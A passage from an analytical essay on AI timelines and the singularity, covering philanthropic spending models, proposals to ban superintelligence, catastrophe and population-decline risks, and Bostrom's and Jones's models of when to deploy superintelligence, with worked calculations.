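The discount rate δ is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ. A donor whose only reason to discount the future is the hazard rate would then spend 4.4% or 1.7% of the fund a year, depending on the hazard rate, whatever return she earned.

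The return doesn't affect the answer because raising it has two effects that cancel. Savings grow faster, but later spending is also larger, so each extra dollar does less good. With a 5% return and a 1.7% hazard rate, for example, the fund and its yearly spending both grow by 3.3% a year, so an extra dollar does about 3.3% less good each year. Adding the 1.7% hazard gives 5%, which equals the return, so the donor breaks even between spending a dollar now and saving it.

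### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021) used a simple mathematical model to confirm that donors should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) used a much more detailed version, in which a single funder divides its money between research on AI safety, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together determine how likely AGI is to go well when it arrives.

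In the model, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% after about a decade. A 2% discount rate covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much progress. The next table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

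| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

One analysis estimated that donors concerned about AI were spending only 1–3% of their money a year at the time, so even someone who expected AGI around 2050 should have wanted them to spend faster. But with a median forecast of about 2050, the exact schedule mattered fairly little. Compared with spending a flat 4% a year, the best schedule improved the result by about 12% if the problem was easy or of medium difficulty, and by less than 2% if it was hard. With a 2030 median, the gain was as high as 39%.

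Much of the case for spending soon comes from their inputs. Cook guessed that in 2022 a given sum bought only 60% as much influence over AI developers as it had in 2015, a fall of about 7% a year. He expected it eventually to buy 2% as much. A donor who wanted influence would therefore need the high returns in the last row of the break-even table for saving to be worthwhile.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out most research that other people would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer think this is probably its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, because by 2050 others might have solved the problem or made today's research irrelevant.

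The $4 billion also came from an estimate that soon proved badly wrong. It put all the money committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, at $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Savings can be lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and a donor should subtract that risk from the return she expects.

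### The dispute among funders in 2026

Will MacAskill has made a new case for saving, but it assumes that AI will transform the world soon. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), he and Tom Davidson discuss the idea that investors who take transformative AI seriously could multiply their money by 10 to 100. Donors could then spend most of that money during the intelligence explosion, when they could hire AI workers instead of struggling to recruit people.

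On this view, savings can still do good after AGI arrives, so the break-even rule is too pessimistic in treating them as worthless from then on. Suppose a saved dollar would do half as much good after AGI as it does now. With a 4.4% hazard rate and no other fall in value, the return a donor needs to break even would drop from 4.6% to about 2.2%. If a saved dollar did more good after AGI than before, a higher hazard rate would be a reason to save.

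In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their money before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by the funding organisation Manifund, proposes 30–50%. If the giving is spread evenly from August 2026, when she replied, her proposal comes to about 9–15% a year, compared with 1.5% for MacAskill's estimate.

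Her main objection is that other donors will get richer too. Many people who have promised to donate hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI that they can't easily sell yet. She imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until it grows to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the $10 billion might be only 1% of a $1 trillion total. If impact depends on a donor's share of the funding, the donor would lose nearly all of their impact by waiting.

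Carol N also argues that organisations need time to discover what works and earn trust, however much money they receive later. MacAskill similarly worries that his case might fail if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only through a slow sequence of real-world attempts, which AI workers couldn't speed up.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a stronger objection, that saved money will arrive after the outcome is settled. He argues that by then either people will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. A comment under Carol N's essay quotes him, and she replies that he and MacAskill have different aims. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he puts more weight on improving them than on preventing extinction. A donor who mainly fears extinction has much less reason to wait.

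*we need unhobbled donors* also favours spending quickly. It says that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028, because politicians are still forming their positions on AI and talented young people are still choosing careers. Those opportunities will matter less if the singularity is decades away, since there will be other elections and graduates before then.

A late arrival weakens MacAskill's argument too, because AI shares might perform badly for years if progress disappointed investors. A donor who puts all her savings into AI companies will have the most money if AI arrives soon and perhaps very little if it arrives late. Someone saving for the 2040s should therefore also own other assets.

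### Which work gains from waiting

Research that depends on the details of future AI systems gains the most from waiting. Suppose, in line with Ord's guess about nearsightedness, that it would do ten times as much good in 2046 as now, an improvement of about 12% a year. The chance that AGI won't have arrived by then is 41% with a constant 4.4% hazard rate and 71% with a constant 1.7% rate. Waiting would therefore multiply the expected value of this work by about 4 or 7, even without any return on savings. That holds only for research that would be useless if AGI came early. Tests of today's AI systems are the opposite case, because they help most if AGI arrives soon and may be out of date by 2046.

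Work that AI could do cheaply later may also be worth postponing. Forethought suggests using AI researchers to advance neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). But donors would need some understanding of these subjects beforehand to judge the AI's answers.

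It is usually better to start building a movement or a profession now than to wait. If one hour of recruiting now produced a hundred hours of work over twenty years, that would be a return of about 26% a year, far more than most investors can expect. The advantage shrinks as the easiest recruits join. The hazard rate also affects recruiting as much as saving, because the benefits of both come later, so a higher hazard rate favours direct work over either.

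Waiting hurts physical preparations that have to go through several slow stages. For example, a commenter on Carol N's essay wants people to grow crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and build pilot factories well before AGI, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to its arrival. Money saved until then could pay for many more experiments at once, but it couldn't make the crops grow faster.

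## What could make a singularity more likely to happen at all

An action can change whether a singularity comes, when it comes or how well it goes. Preventing a nuclear war mainly affects whether it comes, since a collapsed civilisation wouldn't build AGI. Research on growing food in a nuclear winter could also determine whether anyone builds AGI, and could help people survive the dangerous years around it. Building more chip factories mainly affects when a singularity comes, because slower construction would probably lead to the same technology a few years later. Alignment research mainly affects how well it goes.

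Will MacAskill makes a similar division in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book about helping people who will live long after us. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, his three methods are progress, survival and trajectory change (improving the course of a civilisation that survives).

If a superintelligence killed everyone, that would still be a singularity, because smarter-than-human intelligence would have driven the change. A catastrophe can prevent a singularity only if it happens first.

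### The singularitarians

Around 2000, a small group of technology enthusiasts set out to bring about a singularity. "Singularitarian" had meant someone who thought that technological progress would cause a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then aged 20, redefined the word in *The Singularitarian Principles* to mean "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Singularitarians also had to want a singularity for everyone, so a person who hoped to become superhuman and leave the rest of humanity behind didn't qualify.

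Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survived long enough, someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He thought people could choose only which came first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Among superweapons, he most feared nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, which he thought would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war. He still opposed banning it, arguing that a ban in Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who had regulated nanotechnology would regulate AI next.

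Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed speeding up AI development by having volunteer programmers and a new industry build an AI that could redesign itself until it surpassed people. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, because he thought destructive nanotechnology might arrive soon afterwards. The Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in July 2000, soon replaced the open-source plan with a private research team. By the end of 2010, there had been neither such an AI nor a nanotechnology war. Yudkowsky had allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but the deadline he used to justify the hurry was wrong.

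By then he had also changed his mind about hurrying. In 1997 he had argued that a superintelligence would be moral, a mistake he describes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* on the site Read the Sequences. He later accepted that developers would have to make AI friendly, but he still didn't feel that they could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on the same site, he recalls believing that if humanity survived, an intelligence explosion would follow and the resulting AI would be too smart to go wrong.

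In late 2002 he realised that his 1997 designs would have been fatal if they had worked at all. He decided to stop until he knew how to proceed safely. He had been comparing his project with its rivals, but even the best project available could still kill everyone.

The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The Decoder reports that in a 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. He has changed his mind about how well a singularity would go, but he could still be right that deliberate effort affects whether one happens.

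The word "singularitarian" is still used, but with a weaker meaning. David Wood, who calls himself one in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, uses it to mean someone who believes that AGI could come within a few decades, that people would struggle to control it, and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful. A person could believe all of that and still want to make a singularity less likely.

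### Goertzel's conditional date

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, treated the date of the singularity as dependent on how hard people try to bring it about. His 2006 talk was called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that three years later he told an audience he had seven years left, but added that the ten years had assumed people really tried. He made that condition explicit in "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try", which also became the title of a book. In *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…*, Goertzel describes the book as a collection of essays from 2008 to 2011 with introductions he added in late 2014.

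Most forecasters treat the date of the singularity as something to discover, but Goertzel treated it more as something that depends on how many people work on it. That is partly right, because a technology nobody funds won't arrive. But his ten-year forecast is hard to test because he didn't say how many researchers or how much money it would take. When 2016 passed without a singularity, he could say that people hadn't tried hard enough. If we start the ten years in 2023, when companies began spending heavily on AI, they end in 2033.

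Extra effort usually affects when a technology arrives much more than whether it arrives. Doubling the number of researchers could, for example, lead to the missing ideas being found in 2036 instead of 2046. That would change whether a singularity happens only if something would have stopped the slower search before it succeeded.

### Catastrophe before a singularity

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vernor Vinge (2007) considered what might stop a singularity. He still called it the most likely non-catastrophic future, but thought that if it didn't come, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

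Nuclear war was one of his main worries. He described 1970–1990 as a narrow escape, when countries might have fired tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He thought a similar standoff could easily return, especially if environmental problems made countries more hostile. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expresses a similar fear in *The Singularity Is Far*, writing that earlier civilisations destroyed themselves locally, whereas a modern one could leave no survivors to start again.

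A collapse that people survived might only postpone a singularity. Vinge called a repeating cycle of collapse and recovery the Wheel of Time. He found it much more plausible than uninterrupted progress, but said we know almost nothing about how far civilisation would fall or how long it would take to recover. Survivors would have to rebuild the industries that make advanced chips.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.2% chance of an event that ends civilisation permanently. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true one. The chance that the event happens within *n* years is:

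1 − 0.998ⁿ

The table compares this rate with one half as high.

| Years until the singularity would come | Chance of catastrophe first at 0.2% a year | Chance at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 2% |
| 40 | 8% | 4% |
| 500 | 63% | 39% |

Halving the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point if the singularity were five years away, and by nearly four points if it were forty. That makes protection almost eight times as valuable in the forty-year case. Slow projects also become worthwhile, because a programme that took ten years to halve the risk would achieve nothing within five years, but over forty it would cut the chance of catastrophe from about 7.7% to 4.9%.

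This way of thinking also makes Yudkowsky's old race easier to assess. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a singularity and *c* the yearly chance of a catastrophe that rules one out. If both stay constant and small, the chance that the singularity comes first is about:

*h* / (*h* + *c*)

With the 1.7% hazard rate (*h*) implied by LEAP's medians and a 0.2% risk of catastrophe (*c*), the chance that a singularity happens at all is 89%. Doubling *h* or halving *c* would raise it to 94%. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought *c* would soon become very high, which would have made speeding up AI valuable. If *c* is a fraction of a percent, speeding up AI can add only a few points, and it may leave developers less time to make AI safe.

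Governments can lower *c* now by making accidental nuclear war less likely and improving defences against pandemics. Vinge preferred self-sufficient settlements in space, so that no disaster on Earth could kill everyone. He thought launch costs, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, would have to fall at least tenfold first. He suggested that governments promise a fixed amount of business each year to any company that reached a target price. Settlements that could survive without Earth would probably take many decades to build, so they could protect only a late singularity.

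### A lasting ban

Governments could also prevent a singularity deliberately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposed by MIRI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence and check that members complied. People could keep using current, safe AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

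Members would have to restrict research as well as training. If algorithms kept improving at the 3.5-fold yearly rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then after five years under a fixed limit on computing power, a permitted training run could do what would have taken about 500 times as much computing power at the start. A ban on research would slow this improvement, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect new ideas than to count chips.

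If a ban on advanced AI fails even once, there might be no chance to restore it. A ban with a 2% chance of breaking down each year would have only about even odds of lasting 34 years. That would be long enough to turn an early singularity into a late one, but preventing one for centuries would require a far more reliable ban. Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that rogue states would defeat any ban on dangerous technology. He and Soares now argue, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that monitoring and strict enforcement could work, and that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent. States have built nuclear and biological weapons despite those treaties, but advanced AI chips come from very few factories, which should make them easier to monitor.

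Anyone who wants superintelligence eventually, but not yet, should care how a ban would end. MIRI's proposed agreement would last until development could proceed without risks such as extinction, war and misuse. If that condition meant no risk at all, the ban might never end, because nobody can prove that a new technology is perfectly safe. Drafters could make this less likely now by specifying what evidence of safety would be enough to end the ban and who would judge it.

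### Technical and economic limits

The brain is strong evidence that the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence. It also runs on little power, which Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* puts at around 10 watts, about a tenth of what a laptop uses. This doesn't prove that engineers can copy what the brain does, or that minds far above the human level are possible. Wood compares AI research to travelling at a steady speed towards a swamp of unknown vegetation, which could hold up the vehicle indefinitely.

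Shortages of chips, energy or money would more likely delay AI than stop it for good. Vinge describes how a delay might last much longer, in a scenario he calls the Age of Failed Dreams. People never work out how to write software that uses the growing power of computers, and larger and larger projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for better hardware, so manufacturers improve it more slowly, even though physics would allow further progress. Research that relied on each new generation of computers then slows as well, and by 2040 the singularity still has not happened.

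So far, the opposite has happened. In Vinge's scenario, software engineers still write the software, but AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and chipmakers can't meet demand. A financial crash could still start the decline Vinge describes, because investors are spending far more than AI companies earn. Companies would then have less money for new experiments, but they would keep the working systems, the published research and most of the chips, so they wouldn't have to start again.

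Governments and universities can prepare for a crash in AI investment by supporting several approaches to AI and keeping experienced researchers in the field when private money runs out. This would help if large language models reached a dead end. A government that fears AI more than stagnation has good reason not to provide this support.

### Shrinking populations and harder ideas

Economic growth could fade without any single disaster. In economists' usual models, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, and more people discover more of them. But ideas tend to get harder to find. Charles Jones and three co-authors estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A growing population can make up for this by supplying more researchers, but a shrinking one can't do so indefinitely.

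Economists have usually assumed that the world's population would keep growing or level off. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers what happens if it falls. He reports that women have an average of 1.7 children in high-income countries as a group and 1.8 in the United States, compared with about 2.1 for a stable population. In standard models, a permanent decline means that living standards stop rising while humanity gradually disappears. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that he calls this future the Empty Planet, and the alternative, in which population and living standards both grow, the Expanding Cosmos.

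The result follows from adding up all future research. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, then, measured in years of research at today's level, the total is:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

All future generations together would do only as much research as today's researchers could do in a century, so nobody would ever build AGI if it needed more than that.

A century of research at today's level would add far more than all the work done so far, because AI research has grown so fast. If the total effort to date doubles every ten years, a year's effort now equals about 7% of that total. A hundred years at that rate would make the total eight times as large, which is three doublings. If each doubling halves the chance that the missing ideas remain undiscovered, that chance would fall to about 12.5%. So even if the number of AI researchers started shrinking tomorrow, they would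 probably find the ideas eventually.

The research workforce can also grow while the population shrinks. Tripling the share of people who do research would offset about 110 years of 1% annual population decline. AI could also do more of the research. Population decline is therefore a serious obstacle only if many decades pass before AI can replace researchers.

The decline would also be slow. Geruso and Spears (2023) ask people who care about the distant future to consider that a few centuries of population decline could leave only a few million people. At 1% a year, a fall from eight billion to eight million would take almost 700 years. Birth rates could recover in that time, especially if groups with large families made up a growing share of the population.

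MacAskill worries less about the growth lost to stagnation than about its danger. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, summarises the concern as being that stagnation would prolong a period of high existential risk. People would still have the weapons to destroy themselves but would develop better protection slowly or not at all. At the illustrative risk of 0.2% a year, five centuries of stagnation would bring a 63% chance of catastrophe.

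Nobody yet knows how to raise birth rates reliably. A version of Geruso and Spears's chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, compares the subject with climate science fifty years ago, when researchers could measure the problem but didn't have the tools to solve it. It therefore recommends more research before large policies. But Jones finds that if governments delay the right policies, even the best remaining path can end in stagnation. In the meantime, countries could train talented people who now have little chance of becoming researchers. That would help science and the people themselves, whether or not it led to a singularity.

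### Whether raising the chance is desirable

Many people would prefer a world without superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants a permanent legal ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. MIRI is less opposed to superintelligence in principle, but the *Summary* of its treaty says that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. If so, making a singularity more likely today also makes a catastrophe more likely. The claim is disputed. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) finds that the book's conclusion depends on questions that remain open.

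In Vinge's most hopeful scenario without a singularity, the Golden Age, the population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to work out what they had learned too quickly to understand. They could also test important changes gently, over generations. Vinge doubted that events would go so well, and people would still have to avoid nuclear war for all that time.

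Suppose a good singularity is worth 1, a disastrous one 0, and a future without one *w*. Making a singularity more likely is then worthwhile only if its chance of going well is greater than *w*. Someone who thinks a future without a singularity would be 80% as good as a good singularity would need that chance to be above 80%, while someone who expects such a future to end in stagnation or nuclear war might accept much worse odds.

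Those odds can change, and people who don't build superintelligence this century could still build it in the next. A disastrous superintelligence can't be undone, so someone unsure whether a singularity would be good has reason to prevent extinction and permanent collapse without also pushing for AI. A singularitarian and a supporter of Miotti's ban could both fund the same pandemic defences, even though only the singularitarian hopes they will help bring about a singularity.

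## Whether sooner or later would be better

Governments and AI companies can influence when a singularity comes by speeding up or slowing down AI research. A year's delay might give people time to prevent a catastrophe, but anyone who dies during that year will miss whatever good the singularity brings. Which date is better depends mainly on how quickly the danger falls during a delay and on whether the interests of people who don't exist yet count.

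### What speed could save and delay could buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. He argues that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases, reverse ageing and make people far richer, and that the sick and the poor would gain most. It might also protect people from other catastrophes, for instance by helping governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

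Another argument for speed is that delay might let a less careful developer finish first. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 30% chance. If a year's pause makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to finish first, the pause adds one percentage point to the overall risk. The pause then makes the world safer only if the extra time reduces the risk by more than one point.

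Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, and legislators more time to write rules and set up bodies to enforce them. It could also let the public decide whether to take the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In a discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that this analysis leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the risks can inform it. But superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused the risk.

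### A small risk against an enormous delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. He assumes that an average star could support ten billion people. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars, so it could hold about 10²³ people at a time. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second that settlement is delayed.

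Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, despite this seemingly overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can delay technology by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing all of it. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk worth more than ten million years of delay. At that ratio, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

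This argument gives potential people the same weight as actual ones. Many people reject that, and Bostrom also considers the view that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If some of them could live to benefit from advanced technology, speed matters too, because they might otherwise die of old age first. In 2003 he didn't calculate how to balance speed against safety for them.

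### A rule for people now alive

Suppose a good singularity gives everyone then alive a very long life, and a catastrophe kills everyone. Let *m* be the yearly death rate, *S* the present chance of success, and Δ the amount by which a year's wait would cut the chance of catastrophe. Someone who waits has to survive the year as well as the singularity, so waiting pays when:

(1 − *m*) × (*S* + Δ) > *S*

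For small numbers, this means that Δ must be more than about *m* × *S*. With a 0.8% death rate and an 80% chance of success, that is:

0.008 × 0.80 = 0.0064, or 0.64 percentage points

For waiting a year to be better, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 19.4% or less. If there is also a 0.2% chance each year of some other catastrophe that kills everyone, the required reduction rises from about 0.6 to about 0.8 percentage points.

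Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times as high. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left and divides one by 40. That is a reasonable average over the rest of their lives, but the share who will die next year is much lower, because most are young or middle-aged. The lower rate fits a pause of a year or two better, but over several decades the death rate among people now alive would climb as they aged. The next table gives the necessary cut for both rates.

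| Present chance of catastrophe | Cut needed, 0.8% death rate | Cut needed, 2.5% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 0.64 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 0.16 points | 0.50 points |

Waiting is easiest to justify when the danger is great, because people who die during the wait would have had a smaller chance of a good outcome. At a 5% risk and the higher death rate, safety work would have to remove nearly half of the danger to justify a year's wait.

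Under this rule, how much a wait must cut the risk also depends on a person's chance of dying during it. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year. If the chance of success is 80%, she gains from a one-year wait that cuts the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. A patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of 8 points or more.

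### Bostrom's models of the best date

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which implies an average of 1,400 more years of life. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

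The highest acceptable risk is about 97% if success cures ageing, but 33% if success adds only 20 years of life.

His second model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed share each year. At the best date, the yearly fall in risk equals *m* × *S* minus 0.07 points. The 0.07 points account for the year people live through while waiting. The table shows how long people now alive should wait at the 2.5% death rate.

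| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work moves very fast, and usually pointless if it moves very slowly. The longest waits make sense when the risk is large and safety work is reducing it steadily but not quickly.

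Small changes in the assumptions can change these results sharply. In the table, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% of its level each year, it is best not to wait. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, it is again best not to wait.

A third model separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year, which nearly halves the risk in 1.3 years. Before AGI exists, he assumes risk falls by 5% a year, so the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

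He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it widely. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and the initial risk is 50%. If people could choose any speed, the best option in the model would be to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 19 years early. On these assumptions, a late singularity is bad for people now alive. But the model's rates of safety progress are guesses, and nobody can build AGI on demand.

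Fewer people would die during a long wait if medicine improved without AGI, and Bostrom considers such improvement more plausible if AGI takes several decades. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive at the end of the delay.

He also models tests that an AI system can pass or fail. Developers who follow the tests launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one version of the model, this shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

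Critics of the paper mostly object to whose interests it counts and what it assumes those people want. Kulveit pointed out that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own life-years leaves out both. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's view all things considered, but that it could be part of a fuller one. He left for future work the question of which date would minimise existential risk.

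### If future generations count, or the danger stops falling

The same rule applies for someone who cares equally about future generations, but *m* becomes the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe not caused by AI, because old age doesn't end humanity. At an illustrative 0.2% a year and an 80% chance of success, waiting is better if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.16 percentage points a year. That threshold is a quarter of the one for people now alive, but far above the ten-millionth of a point implied by *Astronomical Waste*, which compares risk only with lost time.

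The table starts from a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first two rows use the formula from Bostrom's second model, and the last row uses the same formula without its small correction.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.8% (present world death rate) | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.2% (other existential catastrophes) | 23 years | 2% |

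People who agree completely about the technology could therefore disagree by two decades about the best date. The middle figure, 11 years, is somewhat too long because people now alive would age during the wait. The last row resembles an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), in which accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

All three waits depend on the risk continuing to fall. If safety researchers ran out of useful ideas and the risk stayed at 15%, more people would die with each further year of delay, and AI would be no safer. People would then have to choose between launching at 15% and giving up superintelligence, at least until someone had a new idea. A delay that also halted safety research would have the same problem from the start. The value of a delay therefore depends less on its length than on what safety researchers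 can do during it.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. By that model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because 10% growth divided by 1% risk is ten. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption.

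How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start. Jones made up both yearly risk figures, so the model shows only how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

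He also considers a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich. In the more cautious version of his model, well-being has a ceiling. If death is worth 0 and an average American life today is worth 6, a life with infinite wealth is worth 7, which would justify at most a one in seven risk of death, or about 14%. People with very little would gain more and might reasonably accept a larger risk.

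Longer lives are a key exception for Jones, because additional years lose value more slowly than additional money. If AI greatly reduced death rates, people might reasonably accept much larger risks. Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher than 14% largely because they depend mostly on 1,400-year lives. Someone who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little would want to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems unattractive now mainly because of illness and loneliness.

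Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include the safety gained from a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected results do support pausing in some cases. Such models help show what a decision depends on, but they are a weak basis for choosing a date.

### What an extra year or a decade would have to achieve

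Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for "an extra year or two". At a 0.8% annual death rate and a 20% risk of catastrophe, one extra year would need to cut the risk by about 0.64 percentage points to offset the deaths during the delay, and two years by about 1.3. That is a modest requirement if developers use the time for safety work. On Bostrom's assumptions, the extra time would do far more good just before developers deployed AGI than now.

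The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but their action delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists three main measures: slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

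The two governments would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Developers would spend about a decade solving alignment, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. The economy would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

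At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk to about 13%, or a 50% risk to about 46%. At Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, a 20% risk would have to fall by about 23 points, which is impossible, so no amount of safety work could justify the delay. The lower death rate is probably more accurate over a single decade. Plan A might also reduce the death rate, because people would already have AI good enough to transform medicine. A smaller cut in risk would then justify the delay.

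### Competition, enforcement and stored-up computing power

Bostrom thinks a pause has the fewest side effects when a leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's promised delay of its next model could be a pause of this kind. But Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so Anthropic could secure Amodei's extra year or two only if its rivals slowed down as well.

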